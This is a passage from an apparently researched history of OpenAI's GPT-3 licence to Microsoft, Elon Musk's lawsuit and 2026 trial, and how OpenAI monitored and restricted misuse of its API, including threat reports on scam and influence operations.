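The clearest failure of joint oversight concerned a later model. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without first getting approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft initially denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models, but later confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft had skipped this step even though its own customers had to ask permission before using the models. The tests were small and Microsoft could end them at any time, which would have been impossible if the model file had been published. Still, the case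 shows that OpenAI could not assume its licensee would follow an agreed procedure.

### Wider rights, then the end of exclusivity

While Microsoft was building these products, it was also negotiating a further deal with OpenAI. In February 2021 Altman emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money". The two companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March and kept it private until January 2023, according to GeekWire. Until then, the public knew about the GPT-3 licence but not about the new investment or the broader rights that came with it.

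| Date | Microsoft's investment or stake | Rights to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | An exclusive licence to commercialise one model for one year |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion more | Wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion more | Wider rights again |
| October 2025 | About 27% of the company | Exclusive rights until AGI, and a licence to models and products through 2032 |
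| April 2026 | Still a major shareholder | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

Microsoft was afraid of depending on a supplier that might outgrow it. In April 2022, as it prepared the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had used Microsoft's operating system in its personal computers in the early 1980s, and Microsoft went on to become the more powerful company. With rights to the models, Microsoft would still have something to sell if its relationship with OpenAI failed.

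The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI. This made the definition of AGI commercially important, because OpenAI could in principle end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that it had built AGI.

The companies changed this when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) wrote that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end at AGI, but its licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The agreement did not cover OpenAI's future consumer hardware.

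Microsoft also said that its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. This earlier deadline did not apply to model weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, because they did not count as research. The companies had been vague in 2020 about what "licensing GPT-3" involved, but by 2025 they were stating publicly that Microsoft had rights to the weights of OpenAI's models.

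Under another item on the October 2025 list, OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". Microsoft did not say what the criteria were. The wording suggests that the contract had previously restricted such releases in some way, though OpenAI had already published two open-weight models that August. Together with the 2019 ban on open-sourcing one model, this makes it fairly clear that OpenAI's decisions about openness depended partly on negotiations with its largest investor.

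On 27 February 2026, after OpenAI announced new investors and partners, the companies said in a joint statement that nothing had changed. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license". On 27 April, the companies announced an amended agreement, and Microsoft (2026) wrote that its licence "will now be non-exclusive" under it.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from the OpenAI products it resold. OpenAI became free to sell its models through Microsoft's competitors. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would expand its work with Amazon first and described a deal with Google as possible.

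AGI also lost much of its importance in the contract. Willison (2026) traced the clause through the companies' statements. In October 2025, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue until the panel verified AGI, and in February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. Under the April terms, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so OpenAI can no longer end them early by building AGI.

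Those payments are 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Axios, up to a cap the companies have not disclosed. GeekWire cited a report by The Information that put the cap at $38 billion. If only payments made under the new terms count toward the cap, OpenAI will reach it after $190 billion in revenue under those terms.

Microsoft now earns much more from OpenAI in other ways. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising. A 20% share of OpenAI's revenue would have come to $10 billion only if OpenAI had earned $50 billion that quarter, and it earned far less. Most of the money was therefore presumably for computing, and Hood's 2019 expectation about Azure was correct.

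The April 2026 terms remain in force as of December 2026. Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud partner and has a licence to its models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can license them to others and sell all its products on any cloud. New products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. The companies did not say in April whether the "capability criteria" for open-weight releases still apply. OpenAI has kept GPT-3's weights private since the exclusive licence ended, so its promise to Microsoft cannot be the only reason it never published them.

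## 2020 to 2026: the charge that OpenAI abandoned openness, and the trial

On 24 September 2020, two days after the licence announcement, a Twitter user complained to Elon Musk that OpenAI was supposed to "democratize this tech". Another suggested the company might as well call itself "ClosedAI". Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, replied that the deal "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted the posts after Microsoft's lawyer questioned Musk about them in court.

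Musk accused OpenAI both of no longer publishing its models and of being controlled by an investor. Either could be true without the other. Other critics suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse to make money, or worried that a few companies would end up controlling a powerful technology. People often treat these four charges as one, but OpenAI has better answers to some than to others.

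### The promise to open source

Musk had complained about OpenAI's secrecy before GPT-3 came out. In February 2020 MIT Technology Review published a profile of OpenAI by Karen Hao, who found it more secretive and competitive than its public image. Musk responded on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open. He added that he had no control over it and that, on safety, he had little confidence in Dario Amodei, who led much of its research.

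The best evidence that OpenAI broke a promise is what it told outsiders in its first year. Altman said that anything it developed would be available to everyone, and OpenAI told the US tax authorities that it would share its software under open-source licences. It did neither with GPT-3. The promise in its 2015 certificate of incorporation was looser, and OpenAI had removed the words "open source" from the certificate before the API launched.

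In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) relied on the looser wording of the certificate. It also cited the founders' emails from 2015 and 2016, in which Musk had accepted that OpenAI would not always share everything. It again left out Ilya Sutskever's remark about recruitment.

This is a strong reply to Musk, who had seen the emails and approved of them, but a much weaker one to anyone else. The founders had privately agreed on a more limited kind of openness than they advertised. Most of the emails stayed private until 2024, so a researcher who turned down a higher salary to join OpenAI in 2016 may have known only what the company said publicly.

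OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less, and it then held back GPT-2 for nine months. Critics can fairly accuse it of promising too much in 2015 and 2016, but these earlier signs weaken their case that GPT-3 was a sudden betrayal.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, also questioned Musk's sincerity. Under cross-examination, Musk acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023, had not open-sourced its latest models. This admission is a reason to doubt that openness was Musk's main concern, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI kept its word.

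### Serving one rich company

Hao made this charge in MIT Technology Review the day after the licence announcement. She wrote that OpenAI was supposed to benefit humanity but was now benefiting one of the richest companies in the world.

The exclusive licence was her best evidence at the time. A judge later revealed stronger evidence: OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft had forbidden it to open-source one model for a year. Musk's lawyers also pointed to the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour and took him back days later. During those days Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. The offer put great pressure on the board, but the board also gave in because most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave.

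OpenAI replied that it could not have continued without a rich partner. In its answer to the lawsuit, it wrote that GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, its first model of this type, released in 2018. It also noted that it had kept selling access to other developers.

OpenAI clearly needed the money, and the claim that only Microsoft benefited was an exaggeration, since hundreds of other companies' applications also used GPT-3. But the cost of computing explains only why OpenAI needed an investor, not why the investor had to have an exclusive licence. Exclusivity was presumably one of Microsoft's terms, and few other companies could have offered OpenAI as much.

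"Captured" was still too strong a word. Microsoft supplied both money and computers, which gave it considerable bargaining power, and it used some of that power to limit what OpenAI could publish. But OpenAI negotiated an end to the exclusive licence in April 2026, and Microsoft's chief executive had worried for years that OpenAI would become the stronger partner.

### Safety as a pretext

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of large language models. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had repeatedly put off their requests for research access to GPT-3, although it had let many journalists use the model. They had to run their tests through a colleague who already had an account.

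Access to GPT-3 depended on more than the risk of misuse. Marcus and Davis were academics who wanted to show how little the model understood. They were unlikely to use it for spam, so fear of misuse is a poor explanation for keeping them out. OpenAI may have preferred users who would praise its product. But it also had tens of thousands of applications, few people to read them and a policy of putting research on bias first, so the delay could have been innocent.

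OpenAI's omissions are better evidence for the charge, because a company that cared only about revenue would have made the same ones. OpenAI had published GPT-2 once it found no strong evidence of misuse, but it never set a test that GPT-3 would have to pass before it published the weights. It also kept the smaller GPT-3 models private.

OpenAI's strongest defence against the charge that it used safety to hide a commercial motive is its own announcement of June 2020, which listed money first among its reasons for choosing an API. Critics can reasonably argue that OpenAI gave safety more weight in public than in its decisions, but that is a different accusation. Judging it requires evidence about what people inside the company wanted, and some of them were more cautious than OpenAI's public position.

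### Concentrated power

Even if OpenAI had broken no promise and was sincere about safety, keeping the weights gave it power over everyone who used the model. In 2020 this power worried people for different reasons. Mark Riedl thought OpenAI's prices favoured established companies, the Twitter user who complained to Musk wanted the technology to be democratised, and Musk was concerned about Microsoft. Musk still had that concern in 2026. According to Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake*, he asked in his testimony whether people really wanted Microsoft to control artificial general intelligence.

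The founders had shared this concern from the beginning. Musk testified that they had set up OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, which he described as profit-driven and closed. If only one company had the most capable AI, it could decide who could use it and on what terms. GPT-3 was far too weak to give anyone that kind of control over society, but OpenAI intended to build much stronger models and might well release them the same way.

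OpenAI replied by accusing Musk of wanting the power for himself. In its answer to his lawsuit, it described the founders' 2017 talks about creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares and control most of the board, at least at first. He told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the largest share because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. That September his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

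Sutskever and the others refused. Sutskever warned Musk against any arrangement "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Altman told the jury in 2026 that the founders had not thought any one person should control artificial general intelligence, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

These emails make it hard to see Musk as a defender of shared control. But they do not refute the charge, because a company can reject one powerful owner and still become too powerful itself. OpenAI's structure was a more relevant defense, since a nonprofit board controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. That defense weakened in 2023, when the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not enforce its decision once investors and staff opposed it.

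### The dissent inside OpenAI

Critics outside OpenAI mostly wanted it to share more. Its best-known internal critics worried that it would release powerful models too soon.

Much of what the public knows about the quarrels among OpenAI's leaders comes from two journalists. Hao expanded her reporting into the book *Empire of AI* (2025), and Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, has also reported on the quarrels. Both had to rely heavily on the memories of people who had taken sides. OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao's book, so she had less of the company's account to compare those memories with.

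According to Hao, Amodei and some of his colleagues were alarmed after the 2019 investment to find out how much of OpenAI's technology Altman had promised to Microsoft. The terms were not what they had understood from him. They feared that if a model proved dangerous, Microsoft could insist on using it anyway, and that the commitments would make its release difficult or impossible to stop. Musk and Hao would later complain instead that the licence kept GPT-3 from the public.

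OpenAI had warned in 2019 that language models larger than GPT-2 might be more dangerous. Hao reports that Amodei nevertheless argued for building GPT-3, a much larger model, as fast as possible and then delaying its release. He wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over its competitors so that its researchers would have time to make a model safe without another company overtaking them.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics cards, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Until then, researchers had considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues doubted it would work, and others thought a more gradual increase would be more scientific and predictable. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever supported him. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman favoured the most ambitious option.

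The plan required OpenAI to keep a long lead over its competitors. If it were 18 months ahead of the nearest one, for example, it could spend a year testing a model and still release it first. If competitors learned enough from OpenAI to catch up in nine months, it would have to cut the testing short or let one of them release first. The GPT-3 paper and the API both worked against the plan by showing competitors that very large models were worth building.

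Hao also questions the assumption behind it, that somebody else would soon have built such a model anyway. She argues that no other company in Silicon Valley or China would have spent so much on the idea before the success of ChatGPT. If she is right, OpenAI created much of the race that it wanted to win. Her claim is difficult to prove because nobody can know what Google would have done without GPT-3.

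Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI with several colleagues at the end of 2020, months after it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders also included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI lost some of the people who knew the model best.

Why they left is disputed. The usual explanation is that they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough, and Hagey found plenty of evidence for it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. One early argument was about whether OpenAI might someday sell artificial general intelligence to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable, but Brockman did not.

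Hagey also describes a struggle over status. Amodei apparently tried to keep Brockman away from the work on language models. Amodei also felt that he got too little recognition and that others left him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. These explanations are compatible, because someone who distrusts a colleague's judgment about safety has good reason to keep him off a project, and the colleague would understandably resent it.

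In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that his group had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialisation. He pointed out that they had built GPT-3 and that he had helped to commercialise it. He said the disagreement was about how to do it. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which sells AI models and needs investors, so he has an interest in saying this. But the company's conduct supports his account, as it has taken billions of dollars from large technology companies and kept the weights of its Claude models private.

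The departures therefore suggest that some senior researchers did not trust OpenAI's leaders to sell powerful models responsibly, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI should have published GPT-3's weights. They also weaken the charge that safety was only a pretext, because Amodei's group had enough influence to shape the GPT-3 project and took the danger seriously enough to argue for delay.

### What Musk took to court

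Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. He started with 26 claims. Tech Brew (2026) reported that only two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, remained when the trial opened in Oakland, California. Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

A charitable trust exists when somebody gives money or property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient has a legal duty to use it for that purpose. A donor who gives a museum money to buy paintings, for example, may have a case if the museum spends it on an office building. But most donations come without such conditions, and a donor who is later unhappy with how the money was used cannot create a trust after the fact.

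In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she saw the case as depending on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. In a motion of October 2025, OpenAI asked her to reject the charitable trust claim and three others without a trial, but the trust claim went to the jury.

Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) described the messages his lawyers used to show that he had attached conditions to the money. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years in 2015, Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman told Musk he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely.

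Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI's mission had been "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but his main accusation was about money. Comparing OpenAI to a nonprofit museum, he said the museum may run a gift shop, but the shop "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos" (quoted in The Next Web). On this analogy, selling access to GPT-3 could have been acceptable if the income had supported the nonprofit's work. Musk testified that he had not objected to OpenAI taking investors, so long as the limit on their returns was not too high.

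OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent them years ago. They also denied that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said that the nonprofit still existed and that its stake in the company was worth about $200 billion.

The trial could not test OpenAI's claim that an API was safer than a download. Neither side asked the jury to decide whether an AI company should publish its weights, and the judge kept most arguments about safety out of the trial. Molo wanted Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, to talk about the danger of human extinction, but the judge did not allow it, saying that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI". When jurors sent questions about AI safety, she did not let the lawyers respond.

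### Musk's post and the deadline

The GPT-3 licence mattered at the trial mainly because of its date. The statute of limitations sets a fixed period for bringing a lawsuit, so much depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim.

devtake, a small technology news site, listed a cut-off date for each claim. If Musk had a claim and knew enough about it before that date, he had sued too late. The dates fit the periods between his possible discoveries and his lawsuits, which he filed in August and November 2024.

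| Claim | Defendants | Cut-off date | Time between Musk's 2020 post and the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 5 August 2021 | About 10 months |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 5 August 2022 | About 22 months |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2021 | Nearly 14 months |

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, cross-examined Musk on 30 April. He first got Musk to acknowledge that he had described himself as literal and as someone who said what he meant. Then he showed Musk the post of 24 September 2020 and pressed him to agree that he had understood, on that day, that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Cohen stopped after Musk confirmed that he had written the post.

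Musk said he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had later reassured him. According to the Mendocino Voice, Altman told him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission and was free to release its technology to the public. Michigan Public reported that Altman sent a text message saying the product would stay open and available to all.

The difference between these two accounts matters. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and planned to accept more customers, so it could truthfully have said that the model would be "available". But if GPT-3 was the model covered by the 2019 agreement, as seems likely, OpenAI could not have open-sourced it during Microsoft's year of exclusivity. A reassurance that it could would have been misleading, and would have given Musk a better excuse for waiting.

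Musk said his trust in OpenAI went through three phases. He was enthusiastic at first, then "a little uncertain", and finally convinced that its leaders were looting the nonprofit. He dated the last phase to Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which the companies announced in January 2023 and which he said he had learned about in late 2022. The licence fell in the second phase. "A little uncertain" is milder than his public description of OpenAI as "captured", though he may have exaggerated on Twitter.

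At the trial, the licence that Musk and many others had objected to in 2020 was mostly a problem for his own side. The more seriously his lawyers treated it as a breach of OpenAI's mission, the easier it was for the defendants to argue that he should have sued sooner. Molo instead presented the 2023 investment as the turning point.

The defendants had other evidence that Musk knew early. OpenAI wrote in its answer to the lawsuit that it had told him about the capped-profit company before announcing it in March 2019, that he had declined shares in it, and that he had raised no objection. Savitt also asked him about a 2018 term sheet and his apparent acceptance of the 2019 and 2021 investments. His silence about the 2021 investment is weaker evidence than his silence about the 2019 one, because OpenAI and Microsoft did not announce the 2021 investment until January 2023. It counts against him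 only if someone had told him about that investment privately.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

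The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. They therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

The verdict does not show how much the 2020 post influenced the jurors. They gave no reasons, and they had heard about several other things that Musk knew before the cut-off dates. Cohen had also used the post to defend Microsoft, but the jury never reached the question of Microsoft's role.

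Musk wrote that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He was right that they had not ruled on the merits, although OpenAI's supporters could reply that the delay was his own. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge thought the appeal might be difficult because the date on which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeals courts look mainly for legal mistakes and are usually reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings.

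News outlets had reported no decision on an appeal by early December 2026. Even if Musk won an appeal, the Ninth Circuit could order another trial without deciding whether OpenAI had ever owed anyone an open-source model.

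## 2021 to 2026: recorded misuse, and which restrictions were lifted or brought back

The trial did not settle OpenAI's June 2020 claim that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an early and fairly frank source. Eight OpenAI staff wrote it after the API had been running for 21 months. The first-named author, Miles Brundage, had also worked on the GPT-2 release.

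### What OpenAI feared and what it found

OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and for people using its code-writing model Codex to produce malware. By March 2022 it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some sent spam for dubious medical products, and others acted out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

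OpenAI also found that one of its main safeguards, limiting the length of GPT-3's output, had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It had set the limits because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, and it tested them by allowing a small number of customers to generate longer texts. It now thought that short posts might be the greater risk, because they could make a misleading story look popular.

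Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could relax a rule for a few customers, watch the result and correct a mistake. If it had published the weights, it could not have limited anyone's output, and it would have learned only about misuse that somebody noticed in public.

OpenAI also admitted that it had responded slowly to some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them, and that it had not removed as much toxic material from the training data as it might have, because it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project while building it. Researchers' standard safety tests were not much help, since some measured only bias about occupations, for example, or used multiple-choice questions, while customers mostly used GPT-3 to write. OpenAI built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It had found that erotic content, among other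 things, was correlated with misuse, as in the case of AI Dungeon.

Some precautions turned out to be good for business. To curb spam, OpenAI had limited how fast customers could send requests, and customers found that the limits also helped them control their spending. Developers also overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and less likely to produce harmful text. OpenAI warned that safety and profit would not always coincide. Fully automated copywriting, for instance, might suit paying customers but fill the internet with poor information.

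### What OpenAI's count leaves out

OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. If it stopped 300 people, for example, it would have missed about 33 others at a 90% detection rate, or 2,700 at a 10% rate. OpenAI did not estimate its detection rate, and it asked readers what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. It had tried to measure the API's effects on society in several internal studies, which "often raised more questions than answers".

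The number of rule violations also doesn't measure harm. Somebody who acts out a racist fantasy alone with GPT-3 breaks OpenAI's rules and could embarrass the company, but may not hurt anyone else. One successful fraud could do more damage than a hundred such conversations.

OpenAI believed it had reduced harm "compared to a more hands-off approach". This is plausible, but nobody released GPT-3's weights, so there is no public release to compare the API with. The API could even have increased some kinds of misuse, because it let people use GPT-3 without special hardware. That probably attracted casual abusers who would never have set up a server with sixteen graphics cards. A public release would have suited determined abusers better, since OpenAI couldn't have cut off their access.

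GPT-2 does not settle the question either. OpenAI found no significant misuse of that model, but it could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded. A developer that hosts its model will usually find more misuse than one that releases it for download, even if less is happening.

### How the restrictions ended

OpenAI removed its restrictions on ordinary developers one at a time, and gave a safety reason for most of the changes.

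OpenAI removed the waiting list first, on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) wrote that progress on its safeguards had made this possible, and mentioned its instruction-following models, a free content filter and its ability to monitor for misuse. Developers still needed a review before launching an application. They also had to be in a supported country, and AIwire reported that Cuba, Iran and Russia were among those excluded. On the same day, OpenAI published a list of forbidden content. It banned all adult content because its filters could not reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material, and said it intended to allow more as the filters improved.

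In August 2022 OpenAI introduced the Moderation endpoint, a free service that checked developers' text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for promotion of self-harm. Like the earlier content filter, it would not have caught a politely written fake review. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described it as faster and more accurate than its predecessor. OpenAI offered it only for text from its own API.

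OpenAI took several months to end its pre-launch review. From 25 October 2022, according to OpenAI's usage policy changelog, developers no longer had to wait for approval, but they still had to register. OpenAI stated on the registration form that they could launch after submitting it if their application followed the rules and sent "end-user IDs", codes that distinguish one user of an application from another. With these codes, OpenAI can trace abuse to a single user without necessarily blaming the developer.

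Two weeks later, on 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. According to its explanation, which a developer copied into the forum discussion *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI expected a combination of automated and manual monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse" and to cause developers less trouble. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the November removal of the review among recent improvements and said that better automated monitoring had "unlocked" it.

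| Date | What changed | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | The waiting list ended in supported countries | Progress with safeguards |
| 10 August 2022 | Developers got the free Moderation endpoint | To help them protect their applications against misuse |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers could launch without waiting for approval | A move to an "outcomes-based approach" |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer had to register applications | Monitoring would prevent misuse better, with less friction |
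| March 2023 | OpenAI announced that it had removed the review | Better automated monitoring |

OpenAI did not publish error rates for its monitoring, so outsiders cannot check whether it had improved as much as the company suggested. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to remove obstacles for paying customers. But the original review had relied heavily on what developers chose to disclose, and it had missed Project December for about a year, so OpenAI may not have given up much protection.

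Three weeks after registration ended, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It would have been hard to keep refusing open-ended chatbots to developers while offering one to the public itself. The March 2023 announcement gave the example of Snapchat, a messaging app with 750 million monthly users. Its paying subscribers could now talk to My AI, a "friendly, customizable chatbot" that ran on OpenAI's API. Eighteen months earlier, Jason Rohrer had lost his access over a similar but much smaller service. The rules had changed a great deal since then, though Snapchat was also easier to hold responsible than a lone game designer, and OpenAI's newer models were better behaved.

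### Checking products and watching what people do

A review before launch can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, but does little about developers who lie or change their product later. Monitoring can catch these developers, as well as users who abuse a legitimate product, but only after the abuse has begun.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that used both ChatGPT accounts and the API. The network, which very probably operated from Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men on to Telegram, a messaging app, where scammers pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

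Under its 2021 rules, OpenAI would have refused an application for a romantic chatbot, so the scammers would presumably have lied in theirs. They would have had to invent a plausible product and record a video of it, which takes more effort than opening an account. OpenAI eventually caught them through monitoring, but by then, according to the company, they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

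The second network posed as law firms offering to recover money lost to earlier scams. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. A request to translate a lawyer's letter is normally harmless, so OpenAI would have had little reason to stop it without other evidence. The network also asked for fake bar association membership cards, which are much harder to explain. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a "meaningful share" of the activity the company investigated fell into this grey zone, where translating a text or changing some code could be either innocent or part of a crime.

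Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. In the March 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it would keep API data for 30 days by default, with stricter options for some customers. It also stopped using that data to train its models unless customers agreed.

### The hackers OpenAI could shut out

The strongest argument for hosting came in 2024. That February, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had closed accounts belonging to groups with links to governments. In a comment to the US telecommunications agency the following month, OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to find and study hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that it could not have disrupted them if the weights had been public, because they could have run the models on their own hardware.

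This is true of any hosted model. Governments can afford the necessary hardware, so the size of a model would not have stopped them. But OpenAI had also found that its models gave these hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities". The case therefore shows that a host can cut off a dangerous customer, but not that doing so prevented much damage. OpenAI was also writing to an agency considering policy on open weights, so it had good reason to choose this example.

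OpenAI has published regular threat reports since then. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported in 20 months. It said the networks' operators were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster", not gaining new offensive abilities from it. Most of the published cases concern ChatGPT accounts, not API customers, so they are better evidence for hosting models in general than for the API that OpenAI launched in 2020.

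A refusal by the model may achieve little. In October 2025, a person with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who was about to become prime minister. The plan included negative comments on social media and complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

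The person's other reports described an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It used several AI models, including copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. The copies ran on its own machines, so nobody could cut off access to them by closing an account.

Hosting ChatGPT let OpenAI see the person's requests, which revealed how the operation worked. Its investigators searched for the hashtags in the progress report and found them on several websites. The campaign had attracted almost no attention. Each YouTube video had fewer than ten views, and no meme they found on the art site Pixiv had more than 108. According to the person's report, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The companies may have done more to limit the campaign than OpenAI's refusal did.

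Bans don't always last. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that a Russian operation OpenAI had exposed in 2024 came back the next year. It tried to generate content about Africa and Britain with OpenAI's models, and made videos with other companies' tools.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another group in Cambodia, which the company began to investigate after a tip from WhatsApp. The tip suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had not found the group first, and may not have been enough. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that an investigation into some AI-generated posts had led to a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

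OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two more operations in October 2026. Russians had used ChatGPT to help run a bogus research centre in Latin America and to write fake leaked documents. The centre's local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for. Unlike some earlier campaigns, this one attracted notice. Some of the centre's false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

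The other operation, which appeared to come from Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications between July 2025 and October 2026. It used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors, and generate batches of short comments for social media. Few people liked or answered the comments, while one of the publications had nearly two million followers on Facebook. In this case the articles seem to have been more successful than the comments, although OpenAI had suggested in 2022 that short posts might be more dangerous than long articles.

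OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia or Iran, and it kept its country restrictions when it ended the waiting list in 2021. Both groups got around them with VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. The restrictions stopped few people who were willing to pay for a VPN.

### Approval comes back for stronger models

In April 2025 OpenAI began to require proof of identity from organisations before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. It said it did this because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules, according to Dataconomy (2025). A person had to show an identity document on the organisation's behalf, and each document could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. Some organisations were not eligible for verification.

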